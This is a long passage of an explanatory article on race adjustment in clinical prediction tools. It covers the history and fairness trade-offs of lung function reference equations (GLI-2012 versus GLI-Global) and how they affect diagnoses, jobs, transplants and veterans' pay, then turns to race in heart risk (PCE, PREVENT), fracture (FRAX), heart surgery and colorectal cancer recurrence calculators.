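Lung specialists interpret breathing tests with equations that predict how well a patient's lungs would work if the patient were healthy. They have no measurement to check that prediction against, whereas kidney specialists could compare each version of their equation with a measured filtration rate. For decades, many of the lung equations gave Black patients a lower expected value than White patients of the same age, sex and height. In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended a single equation for all races. The change affects who gets a diagnosis, who may work as a firefighter, and how much compensation a disabled veteran receives.

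### Measured and expected lung function

In spirometry, the patient takes a deep breath and blows it out as hard as possible into a machine. The machine measures the forced vital capacity (FVC), the total amount of air blown out, and the forced expiratory volume in one second (FEV1), the amount blown out in the first second. A low ratio of FEV1 to FVC points to narrowed airways, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). This ratio varies little between racial groups, so the dispute is mainly about the volumes themselves.

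A volume in litres means little by itself, since tall people have bigger lungs than short people and everyone's lung function declines with age. A reference equation therefore supplies a predicted value, the typical result for healthy people of the patient's age, sex and height. Doctors express the patient's result as a percentage of the predicted value or as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below it:

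z = ((measured / predicted)^L − 1) / (L × S)

Here S is the relative spread of results among healthy people, and L corrects for a lopsided distribution. Doctors conventionally call a z-score below −1.645 abnormal. This cutoff marks the lowest 5% of the healthy reference group, so 5% of healthy people also get an abnormal result.

The society's official statement, *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of a 40-year-old man who is six feet tall and has an FEV1 of 3.50 litres. The equation for White patients predicts 4.50 litres, with a lower limit of 3.56. The equation for African Americans predicts 3.84 litres, with a lower limit of 2.95. His result is therefore abnormal by the White equation, at 78% of predicted, but normal by the African American one, at 91%.

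If a patient is ill, nobody can measure which prediction is right for him. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, describe the predicted value as a counterfactual, because it is the lung function a person would have if their lungs were healthy. Researchers can test the equations on healthy volunteers, but "healthy" usually means only that the person does not smoke and reports no symptoms or lung disease. If members of one group have breathed dirtier air since childhood, even those without symptoms may have smaller lungs than they would otherwise have had. An equation fitted to their data will predict their lung function accurately while making the damage look normal.

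### How race entered the equations

John Hutchinson, a physician who worked for a life insurance company, established the spirometer as a scientific instrument in the 1840s. He sorted his 2,130 subjects by occupation and social position. Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery plantation doctor in the American South, sorted his subjects by race and claimed that Black people's lungs had a "deficiency" of 20%. After the Civil War, Benjamin Gould reported that Black Union soldiers had 4–12% less lung capacity than White soldiers. Bhakta and colleagues note that he ignored the poorer food, more crowded camps and higher rates of tuberculosis among soldiers who had been enslaved. In 1896 the chief statistician of the Prudential insurance company called Black people's smaller lungs proof of racial inferiority, and the Black scholar Kelly Miller replied that living conditions had affected their lungs.

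The modern correction came largely from a 1974 study of asbestos workers in Louisiana. Charles Rossiter and Hans Weill found that Black workers had lower average lung volumes than White workers, and proposed a correction of 13.2%. They argued that the two groups lived and worked in similar conditions, which seemed to leave inherited differences as the explanation. But lungs grow during childhood, and adults who live and work in similar conditions may have grown up in different ones.

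In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, adopted race adjustment in its cotton dust standard. Cotton dust damages the lungs, so the standard required breathing tests for cotton workers. More Black applicants would have failed if OSHA had used the same expected values for everyone. It therefore lowered the expected values for Black workers by 15%, to interpret their results "without inadvertently fostering discrimination in hiring practices". OSHA acknowledged other data that put the difference at 8%.

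The same adjustment could also count against Black workers. A low expected value makes a given breath look healthier, which helps a worker applying for a job but hurts one seeking compensation for damaged lungs. In the 1990s the asbestos manufacturer Owens Corning tried to keep Black workers in Baltimore out of a lawsuit over lung damage by arguing that they did not meet race-specific criteria for impairment. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in March 1999 the judge refused to allow the race-based limits.

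Hospitals were slow to adopt race adjustment. A survey of 181 North American laboratories, published in 1990, found that 53% made no ethnic correction. The American Thoracic Society and its European counterpart began to recommend race-specific equations only in 2005.

### From separate equations to an average

The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research network, published the most widely recommended set of equations in 2012. GLI-2012 used spirometry from 74,187 people in 33 countries who reported no smoking and no respiratory symptoms. It had separate equations for White people (57,395 participants), African Americans (3,545), Northeast Asians (4,992) and Southeast Asians (8,255). Everyone else got an "Other" equation that averaged the four. The labels were crude. Some participants chose their own category, while investigators at certain sites assigned one category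 to everybody. All the data for Black people came from the United States.

GLI-Global, published in 2022, uses the same participants and statistical method but takes only age, sex and height as inputs. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues, 2023) explains that the developers gave more weight to participants from groups that were less well represented in the data. The weights make the four groups count equally, so one African American participant counts about 16 times as much as one White participant. Using the equations doesn't require a patient's race, but the developers needed racial labels to build them. Bhakta and colleagues accordingly call GLI-Global a composite of races.

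Thirty of the 33 participants in the society's workshop supported a race-neutral average. They argued that racial categories vary from place to place and carry little biological information, and that race-specific norms might hide treatable harm. The other three disagreed. One thought it harmful to stop comparing patients with people of their own self-identified group, and believed that differences in body proportions between populations are inherited. Another feared a loss of precision. The third agreed with dropping race-specific equations but objected to using race to construct the average.

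Applying the White equation to everyone would have been simpler and would also have removed race as an input. Ekström and Mannino's *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* (2022) estimates that almost 40% of African American adults could then have been classified as having reduced lung function. Many of them would probably have had no lung disease, and some might have lost access to surgery or jobs. Using an average reduces this problem, though it also lowers the expected value for White patients.

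### The assumption hidden in the average

GLI-Global's developers presented it as making no assumption about how much of the racial gap is due to social conditions. Adibi and Sadatsafavi dispute this. They treat a person's measured lung function as the ideal value that person would have reached without harmful exposures, minus a deficit that the exposures caused. The average gap between White people and another group then has two possible parts, a difference in ideal lungs and a difference in deficits. The share that comes from deficits, which they write as φ, is

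φ = (average deficit in the group − average deficit in White people) / average gap

If φ is 0, exposure explains none of the gap, and a race-specific equation compares patients with the right standard. If φ is 1, exposure explains all of it, and the White equation is the better standard for everyone. Any prediction between the two equations corresponds to a value of φ in between, which for a patient of a given age, sex and height is

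implied φ = (GLI-Global prediction − group's GLI-2012 prediction) / (White GLI-2012 prediction − group's GLI-2012 prediction)

To find an overall figure, Adibi and Sadatsafavi used data from 9,878 adults in the 2007–2012 rounds of the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), an American government survey that included spirometry. For each minority group, they moved the predictions step by step from the group's own equation towards the White one, recalculated everyone's z-scores at each step, and found where the scores best matched those from GLI-Global. The best match was 62% of the way for Black adults and 39% for Asian adults.

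In their earlier analysis of the same survey, they had attributed 26.3% of the Black–White gap in FEV1 and 6.6% of the Asian–White gap to social and environmental conditions. The table shows what the difference means for the 40-year-old in the example, assuming the average shares apply to him.

| Share of the gap due to exposure | Predicted FEV1 | His 3.50 litres as a share of predicted |
|---|---|---|
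| 0% (African American equation) | 3.84 litres | 91% |
| 26% (estimate from survey data) | 4.01 litres | 87% |
| 62% (implied by GLI-Global) | 4.25 litres | 82% |
| 100% (White equation) | 4.50 litres | 78% |

As Adibi and Sadatsafavi make clear, the 62% describes two sets of equations, not the effect of pollution or poverty on lungs. It results from giving four groups equal weight. If the network had collected data from a fifth population with small average lung volumes, the figure for Black Americans would have been lower, even with the same exposures. GLI-Global also lowers White patients' expected values, whereas removing the effects of bad air from the standard would only be a reason to raise Black patients' values. Its defenders can fairly say that they chose an average as a practical compromise, not as an estimate. Even so, a laboratory that uses it acts as though the true share were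 about 62%.

The 26% figure is also uncertain. Bhakta and colleagues cite a systematic review in which socioeconomic factors accounted for between 2% and 43% of the Black–White difference in FEV1. Surveys record an adult's current income, education and surroundings, which are poor substitutes for a history of childhood infections, premature birth and polluted air. An estimate based on surveys could easily be too low, but it could also be too high if income and education are correlated with inherited differences in body shape.

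### Body proportions as a replacement for race

In *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025) investigated which factors race stands in for in lung function equations. They studied healthy adults aged 40 to 80, 3,367 from NHANES and 156,526 from UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. They added measurements to a regression one at a time and recorded how much the race coefficient shrank. After they accounted for age, sex and standing height, sitting height (the length of the head and trunk) explained a further 26% of the Black–White difference in FVC in the American data and 8% in the British data. Exposure to smoke and fine particles was associated with lower lung function but explained almost none of the racial difference in either cohort.

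Adding sitting height and waist circumference to a race-free equation cut the average error for Black participants by 24% in the American NHANES data and 13% in UK Biobank. Adding race to those two measurements improved predictions for Black participants by a further 40% in UK Biobank but by under 1% in NHANES, so the measurements replaced race only in the American data. Race also transferred poorly to groups that the British categories did not cover, raising the average error for Hispanic Americans by 36% in an equation that already had both measurements.

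This resembles using cystatin C in place of race to estimate kidney function, but sitting height has a problem that cystatin C does not. Childhood conditions affect how the trunk and legs grow. If deprivation leaves a person with a shorter trunk and smaller lungs, an equation that uses sitting height will predict small lungs and classify them as normal, much as the race-specific equation did. Bhakta and colleagues raise the same concern. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their study, which scored equations by how well they predicted lung function in people presumed to be healthy. If some of those people had undetected disease, a more accurate equation would partly be describing poor health more accurately.

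### A wrong equation that predicts death better

Nobody can measure what a sick person's lung function would be if they were healthy, so researchers compare reference equations indirectly. They calculate z-scores with each equation and see which scores better predict symptoms, hospital admissions or death. Several such studies found that a single equation for everyone predicted these outcomes at least as well as race-specific ones, and the American Thoracic Society relied on this evidence when it changed its advice.

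Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested this method by including an equation that nobody would defend, which gave every adult the same expected FEV1 regardless of age, sex, height or race. They compared it with GLI-2012 and GLI-Global in NHANES participants who had smoked or had respiratory symptoms or a respiratory diagnosis. Data on deaths come from the survey's 1988–1994 round, with follow-up to the end of 2019, and data on the other outcomes from 2007–2012. The figures are AUCs.

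| Outcome | GLI-2012 (race-specific) | GLI-Global (averaged) | Same value for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
| Death within 20 years | 0.610 | 0.642 | 0.788 |
| Death within 30 years | 0.568 | 0.592 | 0.747 |
| Hospital stay in past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| Breathlessness on exertion | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Cough lasting over 3 months | 0.573 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
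| Phlegm lasting over 3 months | 0.591 | 0.592 | 0.583 |

The equation that ignored every relevant fact about the patient predicted death far better than either serious candidate. Adibi and Sadatsafavi attribute this to confounding by the variables the equation leaves out. The most obvious of these is age. Suppose two healthy men, aged 35 and 75, have FEV1s of 4.5 and 3.0 litres. A proper reference equation puts both at 100% of predicted. An equation that predicts 3.75 litres for everyone puts the younger man at 120% and the older man at 80%. The older man is much more likely to die within 10 years, so the bad equation ranks their risk correctly, even though his lungs are normal for his age. Its z-score partly measures age. The table fits this explanation, because the equation's advantage is large for death, which depends heavily on age, and disappears for cough and phlegm.

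Accuracy in predicting death therefore cannot validate a reference equation, which is meant to separate the effect of disease from everything else that makes one person's lungs smaller than another's. An equation that separates them badly may still leave useful information about death in the score. This also weakens part of the case for GLI-Global. Its scores still differ by race, and Black Americans have higher death rates for many reasons unconnected with their lungs, so part of its lead over GLI-2012 (0.640 against 0.604) may come from those differences. Bhakta and colleagues had already conceded that the better fit to survival could be a coincidence, because lung disease is not a significant cause of the racial gap in mortality.

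But the test showed no clear advantage for the race-specific equations in predicting any outcome in the table. Some of the evidence for a single standard also concerns the lungs more directly. In one cohort, Black and White people with the same percentage of predicted FEV1 had more similar rates of emphysema, a form of lung damage visible on scans, when researchers calculated that percentage with an averaged equation. Among people who had smoked, the averaged equation also matched symptoms and airway structure better. These findings are harder to dismiss as confounding than a difference in deaths, though Bhakta and colleagues describe the associations as weak and hard to apply to an individual patient.

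### Independence at work, sufficiency in the clinic

Z-scores from a race-specific spirometry equation satisfy the fairness criterion of independence, meaning that they have about the same distribution in every group, even though the equation uses race as an input. The equation compares each patient with the average for their own group, which cancels the group difference. Z-scores from GLI-Global, which does not use race, do vary by race. Including race had the opposite effect in the kidney equation because doctors act directly on that equation's output, whereas in spirometry they act on the measured value relative to the output.

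Averaged scores come closer to sufficiency, the criterion that the same score corresponds to the same risk in every group. Adibi and Sadatsafavi trace the evidence back to a 2012 study by Burney and Hooper, which found that a given FVC in litres carried the same risk of death for Black and White Americans. In a later study of NHANES data, Gaffney and colleagues found that Black participants' higher death rate disappeared after adjustment for FVC in litres. With race-specific scores, a Black patient has a lower lung volume and a higher risk of death than a White patient with the same z-score. These studies in effect tested for sufficiency, and the test has the weakness already described, since equal risk of death at equal volume doesn't show that the lungs are responsible for the risk.

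No score can meet both criteria when the groups' outcomes differ, so the choice between them depends on what the score is for. OSHA wanted similar proportions of Black and White applicants to pass, and a race-specific score achieves that. A doctor deciding whom to investigate wants a score that means the same thing for every patient. Medical societies changed the equation mainly with doctors in mind, but employers, insurers and compensation boards use the same test.

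### Who gains and loses a diagnosis

In a 2024 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Diao and colleagues estimated the consequences of the switch. They applied GLI-2012 and GLI-Global to 369,077 people from American surveys and cohorts, UK Biobank and the American transplant list, and scaled the NHANES results up to the national population. By their estimate, about 12.5 million Americans could gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing. The table gives the net changes for Black and White people.

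| Outcome | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Low volumes without airway obstruction | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe COPD | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe work-related impairment | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Lung function too low for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Yearly disability pay for veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

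The number of people found to have low lung volumes without obstruction, which usually leads to more tests, rises by 141% among Black people and falls by 69% among White people. Whether the change helps depends on how many of the new findings are real disease and how many of the lost ones were false alarms, which is unknown from this study. The two sets of equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death with almost identical accuracy (their AUCs differed by no more than about 0.01).

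Switching equations can change millions of results while barely changing accuracy, because the AUC averages over every possible threshold, whereas a diagnosis depends on one. At the usual lower limit of normal, GLI-Global flags more of the Black patients who go on to have a bad outcome and more of those who do not. For White patients, it flags fewer of both. Diao and colleagues found that the new equation mostly replaces one kind of error with another within each group.

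Clinic records show the same shift. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* examines a hospital system that serves many patients with little money or insurance. Recalculating with GLI-Global changed 14.7% of Black patients' FEV1 results from normal to abnormal and none from abnormal to normal. Among White patients, 10.0% changed from abnormal to normal. In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, the corresponding figures were 19.2% for Black patients and 15.0% for White patients, according to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service.

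A lower score helps a patient get a lung transplant sooner. Diao and colleagues recalculated the order of the 2020 waiting list of 1,399 people, which still used spirometry to help set priority. With GLI-Global, Black and Asian candidates would have moved up by an average of 21 places and waited 4.3 days less, while White and Hispanic candidates would have moved down by about 4 places and waited 1.1 days more. Some changes were much larger than average, and one Black woman would have moved up 150 places and waited 4.6 weeks less. The current priority score leaves out spirometry, but doctors still use spirometry to decide when to refer someone for a transplant.

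A lower score can keep a patient from having lung cancer surgery, because surgeons avoid removing part of a lung from someone who would then have too little lung function left. Bhakta and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man about to lose the upper part of his right lung. His expected FEV1 after the operation is 31% of predicted by the Black equation and 28% by the race-neutral average. Below 30%, he needs an exercise test before surgeons can operate. A 2023 study in *JAMA Surgery* by Bonner and colleagues found that surgeons were less likely to recommend such operations for Black patients when they saw race-neutral results. Some of those patients would miss a potential cure and others would avoid an operation their lungs could not support, but nobody knows how many would fall into each group.

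### Jobs and compensation

OSHA's adjustment was meant to prevent the projected changes in employment. The figure of 754,000 covers any Black adult who has worked around dust or fumes and falls below the firefighters' threshold. Far fewer people will lose a job, since the United States has only about a million active firefighters. But disqualifications nearly double among Black adults and fall by a quarter among White adults, and those proportions should hold better for real applicants than the totals do.

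Projections suggest that if the Department of Veterans Affairs adopted the new equation, about 216,000 Black veterans would gain an average of roughly $5,100 a year in disability pay, while about 150,000 White veterans would lose roughly $3,500. *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, reports these figures and notes that the department has questioned them.

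Khazanchi and colleagues argue, more radically, that the occupational thresholds were never well founded for workers of any race. Early American disability assessors used FEV1 as a cheap substitute for an exercise test, but predicted exercise capacity could differ from measured capacity by as much as 150%. This makes FEV1 a poor proxy for the ability to do a job. The 1974 asbestos study also found no racial difference in the breathing capacity that men needed to reach a given level of exercise, which undermines the case for race-specific standards of fitness. Yet a single threshold will exclude more Black applicants, based on a measurement that may have little bearing on whether they can do the work.

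Better tests would avoid much of this conflict. Bhakta and colleagues suggest further assessment for anyone near a threshold, and a baseline measurement before a worker's first exposure to dust. Later results could then be compared with that baseline, which would make the reference equation much less important. Khazanchi and colleagues want replacement systems to give more weight to symptoms and to what the person can do. They also propose that doctors and agencies encourage Black workers to have old impairment ratings recalculated, just as kidney patients had waiting time restored. For workers whose payments would fall, they suggest accepting the old equations for a limited period.

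Occupational rules have changed more slowly than hospital practice. Most states rely on the American Medical Association's guides to rating impairment, which have included a race adjustment since 1984. The guides' editorial panel agreed in July 2024 to adopt GLI-Global, but a year later the change had not appeared in print. As of July 2025, OSHA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health still required race-based equations in some of their programmes. The same lung function measurement from a Black cotton worker could therefore be classed as abnormal at a hospital and normal at work.

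## Heart, fracture, surgery and cancer calculators: race replaced or kept

Researchers can test a calculator for heart attacks or broken hips by following patients and counting how many have one, which they could not do with the lung equations. This better evidence has not produced more agreement about race. The American Heart Association removed race from its calculator and added an optional index of neighbourhood deprivation. Two other bodies kept race in calculators for fractures and heart surgery because they judged that removing it would reduce accuracy most for under-served patients. Researchers studying the return of colorectal cancer found this kind of loss when they left race out of their own model.

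### Four formulas for heart disease

American doctors offer statins, which lower cholesterol, to healthy people whose chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next 10 years is high enough to justify a daily pill. From 2013 they estimated that chance with the pooled cohort equations (PCE), which the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published as four formulas, for Black women, White women, Black men and White men. Separate formulas allow more differences by race than a race coefficient does, because cholesterol, blood pressure and every other input can have a different weight in each group. For a 55-year-old woman without diabetes who does not smoke, with a total cholesterol of 213, an HDL ("good") cholesterol of 50 and an untreated systolic blood pressure of 120, the formula for White women gives a risk of 2.1% and the one for Black women gives 3.0%.

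The separate formulas for Black adults in the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) looked like progress at the time. Khan, Coresh and colleagues (2023), in *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease*, note that the previous American score came from a study of White people in one area. But only 2,641 Black women and 1,647 Black men were among the PCE's 24,626 participants, a small number for two formulas with so many weights. Yadlowsky, Hayward and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations*, found that a third of eligible Black adults got an extreme estimate, either below 70% or above 250% of the figure for a White adult with identical readings. Differences that large in both directions look more like noise than an effect of biology or poverty.

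The outcome the PCE predicted was also too narrow. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that it left out heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. The PCE in effect used heart attack and stroke as a proxy for all cardiovascular disease, so it could predict them correctly and still understate a Black patient's overall risk.

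The PCE's largest error, however, was to overestimate risk for everyone. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) tested the PCE on 6,098 adults who had joined a research cohort in six American cities between 2000 and 2002. In each risk category, participants had 50–64% as many heart attacks and strokes as the PCE predicted. Americans smoke less than they did when the original studies began, and they get better preventive treatment.

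### PREVENT and its accuracy by group

The replacement is PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events). Khan, Matsushita and colleagues derived it from 25 data sets covering 3.28 million adults (*Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, 2024). *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* (2026) reports that 13% of these adults were Black. PREVENT has separate formulas for women and men but not for racial groups. It adds kidney function, estimated with the race-free 2021 equation, and predicts heart failure as well as heart attack and stroke. Doctors can also enter long-term blood sugar, protein in the urine and a postcode, which supplies the deprivation index.

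The heart association's working group decided to leave race out of the equations before anyone fitted them. In its statement, the group explained that race stands in for varied lived experiences, that doctors might mistake it for a biological risk factor, and that including it may imply that racial differences cannot change. These reasons apply whether or not race improves the equations' accuracy.

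In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (2024), Diao, Shi and colleagues pointed to the calibration figures from PREVENT's own validation. For each percentage-point increase in the risk PREVENT predicted, observed risk rose by 1.26 points among Black adults and 1.06 among White adults; the ideal is 1. The PCE's figures were 0.56 and 0.52. PREVENT is therefore better calibrated for both groups, but most of its remaining error is for Black adults, whose risk it underestimates. The PCE overestimated risk by about the same amount in both groups.

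The race-free kidney equation also widened the gap between groups. With PREVENT, though, the developers changed the data, inputs and outcome when they dropped race, so we can't tell from these slopes how much of the gap comes from dropping race. A fair test would be to fit the equations to the same data twice, once with race and once without.

Later studies disagree about whether the shortfall for Black patients is serious, perhaps because they studied different kinds of patients. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, followed 361,778 primary care patients and found that PREVENT predicted heart attack and stroke better than the PCE in every racial group. In Murphy and colleagues' cohort, Black participants had between 94% and 111% of the events PREVENT predicted, depending on the risk category. That result probably overstates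 PREVENT's accuracy, since its developers had used data from the same cohort.

Results are less favourable in poorer populations. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (2026) reports that recent validations found underestimates for Black and socioeconomically disadvantaged patients, veterans, and people who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. PREVENT allows for the chance that a patient will die of something else before having a heart attack, but it treats all such deaths as one category, in which cancer is the most common cause in the general population. As a partial explanation for the underestimates, the paper argues that this allowance is less accurate where overdose, suicide and injury account for more deaths, and that the equations will then understate cardiovascular risk. If so, part of an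 apparent racial error comes from the way the model handles other deaths, and adding race would hide the problem without fixing it.

Measures of discrimination show little of this. In the six-city cohort, a survival-data version of the AUC was 0.730 for the PCE and 0.727 for PREVENT. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* (2026) found a larger difference for cardiovascular death, 0.77 for PREVENT and 0.71 for the PCE, with similar results for Black and White participants, but only 55 people had died.

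Dropping the racial formulas still leaves errors in risk estimates for Asian patients, for whom the PCE never had a formula. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* groups (2026) found that PREVENT mostly overestimated risk in Asian adults and underestimated it in Pacific Islanders, two populations that American records have often combined.

### Who gains or loses a statin

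Because PREVENT's estimates are much lower than the PCE's, fewer people reach any fixed threshold. Diao and colleagues applied both to a national sample of 7,765 adults, keeping the old rule that a 10-year risk of 7.5% justifies a statin. They projected that 14.3 million fewer Americans would be taking a statin or eligible for one. Together with a smaller fall in eligibility for blood pressure drugs, this could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over 10 years, and about 58,000 fewer cases of diabetes, which statins sometimes cause. Black adults would lose eligibility more often than White adults, but the projected increase in heart attacks and strokes was about the same in both groups.

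The heart societies have since adopted PREVENT and changed the thresholds. In their 2025 blood pressure guideline, this had little net effect on who qualifies for treatment. Their March 2026 cholesterol guideline recommends statins at a 10-year risk of 5% or higher. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of adults each rule selects, compared with the PCE and the 7.5% threshold. The White figure in the second row is calculated from the totals for the other groups.

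| Rule | Everyone | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREVENT at 7.5% (Diao and colleagues) | −7.6 | −9.9 | −8.0 | −5.1 | −6.6 |
| PREVENT at 5% (Murphy and colleagues) | −4.8 | −10.1 | about −4.5 | −1.0 | −0.4 (Chinese only) |

The two rows come from different samples, so they are only roughly comparable, but the lower threshold seems to have restored eligibility for most groups and not for Black adults, who made up 27% of Murphy and colleagues' cohort and more than half of the net fall. Whether this harms them depends on whether the old recommendations were right. Among the 506 participants of all races who lost a recommendation, 25 (4.9%) had a heart attack or stroke within 10 years, a rate almost exactly at the new threshold. At that risk, a statin's benefit and burden should roughly cancel out. But statin use rose during the study, and some of those people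 may have avoided a heart attack because they took a statin.

Besides using ten-year risk, the new guideline recommends statins to some adults aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is high, and to most middle-aged people with chronic kidney disease. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, applied all the rules to a national survey and found that eligibility rose from 39.8% to 54.3% of adults, an increase of 11.2 million people. The 30-year rule accounted for about two-thirds of the newly eligible. Race was not significantly associated with gaining eligibility. About 2% of adults lost eligibility, and 16% of them were Black, compared with 10% of the whole sample, but this group included only 80 survey participants.

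The effect of a race-free equation on treatment therefore depends heavily on the rules used with it. A society worried about undertreating Black patients can lower the treatment threshold for everyone, but this also means treating more people of other races who would benefit little.

### Postcodes in place of race

PREVENT's deprivation index combines census measures such as poverty, schooling, overcrowding and car ownership into a score for each postcode. As a proxy, it has clear advantages over race because it is closer to the conditions that probably cause the difference in heart disease, can distinguish a poor White patient from a rich one, and changes if the neighbourhood does. Some evidence suggests that social information improves predictions. Were and colleagues describe a model of deaths in hospital from heart failure whose predictions for Black patients improved when its developers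 added location, income, wealth, language and education.

But an area deprivation score describes a patient's neighbourhood rather than the patient. A lawyer and a cleaner in the same postcode get the same score, and thousands of people may share it. American cities are also racially segregated, so a postcode carries information about race. If the score raises a patient's estimated risk, that may be because deprivation damages the heart or because most people in the area are Black, and the equation's users cannot tell which. To that extent, the score is still a proxy for race, though a less visible one. Including it would be justified if it predicted heart disease among patients of the same race, which a mere stand-in for race could not do.

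In practice the index may have little influence, because doctors can leave it blank, and the patient then gets an estimate based on neither race nor deprivation. Few data sets include the index, and Spitz and colleagues had to leave it out. Murphy and colleagues had it, and found that PREVENT with all three optional inputs gave slightly lower estimates overall than the basic version. They did not report the effect of the index separately.

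Khan and colleagues cite QRISK, the British heart calculator, as a precedent for using a postcode index. The precedent is imperfect because QRISK also uses the patient's ethnicity, and its developers evidently thought each added information the other lacked. Replacing race with the causes it stands in for is sound in principle, as cystatin C showed for the kidney, but a postcode's deprivation score is a much cruder measurement than a blood test.

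### Fracture risk: a dispute between bone specialists

FRAX, a calculator from the University of Sheffield, estimates a person's 10-year risk of breaking a hip or another major bone. Its American version has separate settings for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. According to Vyas and colleagues' 2020 list, the Black setting multiplies a woman's result under the White setting by 0.43, the Asian setting by 0.50 and the Hispanic setting by 0.53. These factors reflect recorded fractures, as Black women in the United States break their hips much less often than White women of the same age.

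American guidelines recommend drug treatment for people with low bone mass whose risk of hip fracture reaches 3%. A woman with a risk of 4% on the White setting would qualify, but on the Black setting her risk would be about 1.7%, too low for treatment to be recommended. A single equation for everyone would give a figure between the two, probably closer to 4% because most hip fractures in the data occur in White women.

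A task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR) reviewed the evidence and in 2024 recommended dropping the adjustment (Burnett-Bowie, Wright and colleagues). It wanted a single model that reflects the American population and includes social factors where they matter. The six eligible studies all came from two cohorts of women, one over 80% White and the other over 99%. In the larger analysis, of 64,739 women, FRAX without a bone scan had an AUC for major fractures of 0.53 among Black women and 0.57 among both Hispanic and White women. These values are only a little better than guessing.

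The International Osteoporosis Foundation rejected the recommendation the same year. In *Race-specific FRAX models are evidence-based and support equitable care*, Kanis, Harvey and colleagues argued on its behalf that a race-free FRAX would unfairly discriminate against Black, Asian and Hispanic Americans. They recommended updating the figures behind the separate versions instead. Critics of FRAX, including Vyas and colleagues, fear that a low estimate will deny a Black woman treatment she needs. Defenders of the race-specific versions are concerned that a race-free estimate will be too high and lead her to take a drug for a fracture she was unlikely to have.

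The task force's AUC figures support its case less than they seem to. Multiplying every Black woman's risk by 0.43 leaves the ranking of Black women unchanged, so the AUC of 0.53 within the group would be about equally poor without the adjustment. Such a low AUC is a reason to distrust FRAX as a whole. The adjustment affects calibration, which is hard to judge because the cohorts included few fractures in Black women. The foundation argues more convincingly that fracture rates differ greatly and that ignoring this would produce large errors. But a factor based on old national rates may be out of date, and it assumes the same proportional reduction in risk for every Black woman.

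### Heart surgery

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons publishes a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications from heart operations. According to Vyas and colleagues, recording a patient as Black raises some of these estimates by up to 20%, for example from 2% to 2.4%. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that this society and the one defending FRAX are the two that have refused to remove race, both arguing that removal would disproportionately reduce accuracy for under-served groups. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons explained its position in a March 2023 letter to the federal agency that was reviewing race in clinical algorithms.

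Here a higher risk estimate can disadvantage the patient. A surgeon might hesitate at 2.4% over an operation that would go ahead at 2%, although few decisions can depend on so small a difference. The patient would want to know about a risk that is really higher, but if the estimate is higher because Black patients more often have surgery in worse hospitals, it would be too high for a Black patient at a good one.

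The society also uses its models to compare hospitals, by checking each hospital's results against those expected from its patients' risks. A model without race could make a hospital with many Black patients look worse than it is, and might encourage surgeons to turn such patients away. A model with race avoids this, but it also builds any worse care that Black patients receive into the expected results, so that care no longer counts against the hospital. Race can therefore be a defensible input for advising a patient but a troubling one for grading a hospital, or the reverse.

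### The return of colorectal cancer

Doctors use the risk that colorectal cancer will return after surgery to decide how closely to follow a patient. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compares models with and without race, fitted to the same 4,230 patients of a large health system in southern California. This comparison is missing for PREVENT.

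The race-free model was less well calibrated for minority patients than for White patients, and it missed more of their recurrences. Among patients whose cancer returned, it had classed 12.0% of Hispanic patients and 3.1% of White patients as low risk. With race in the model, the figures were 9.2% and 7.9%. Letting the other predictors have different weights in each group, or fitting separate models, brought no further improvement, probably because the groups were too small, which was also the weakness of the PCE's separate formulas.

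This is the most direct evidence that leaving race out can hurt the patients it is supposed to protect. However, most of the 7.6-point narrowing of the gap in missed recurrences came from missing more recurrences in White patients (4.8 points). Missing fewer in Hispanic patients contributed 2.8 points, and the confidence intervals for the two Hispanic figures overlap heavily. The whole change counts as an improvement under the criterion of separation, which requires equal error rates, but someone who cares about each patient's health should put more weight on the better calibration.

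### The welfare argument for using race

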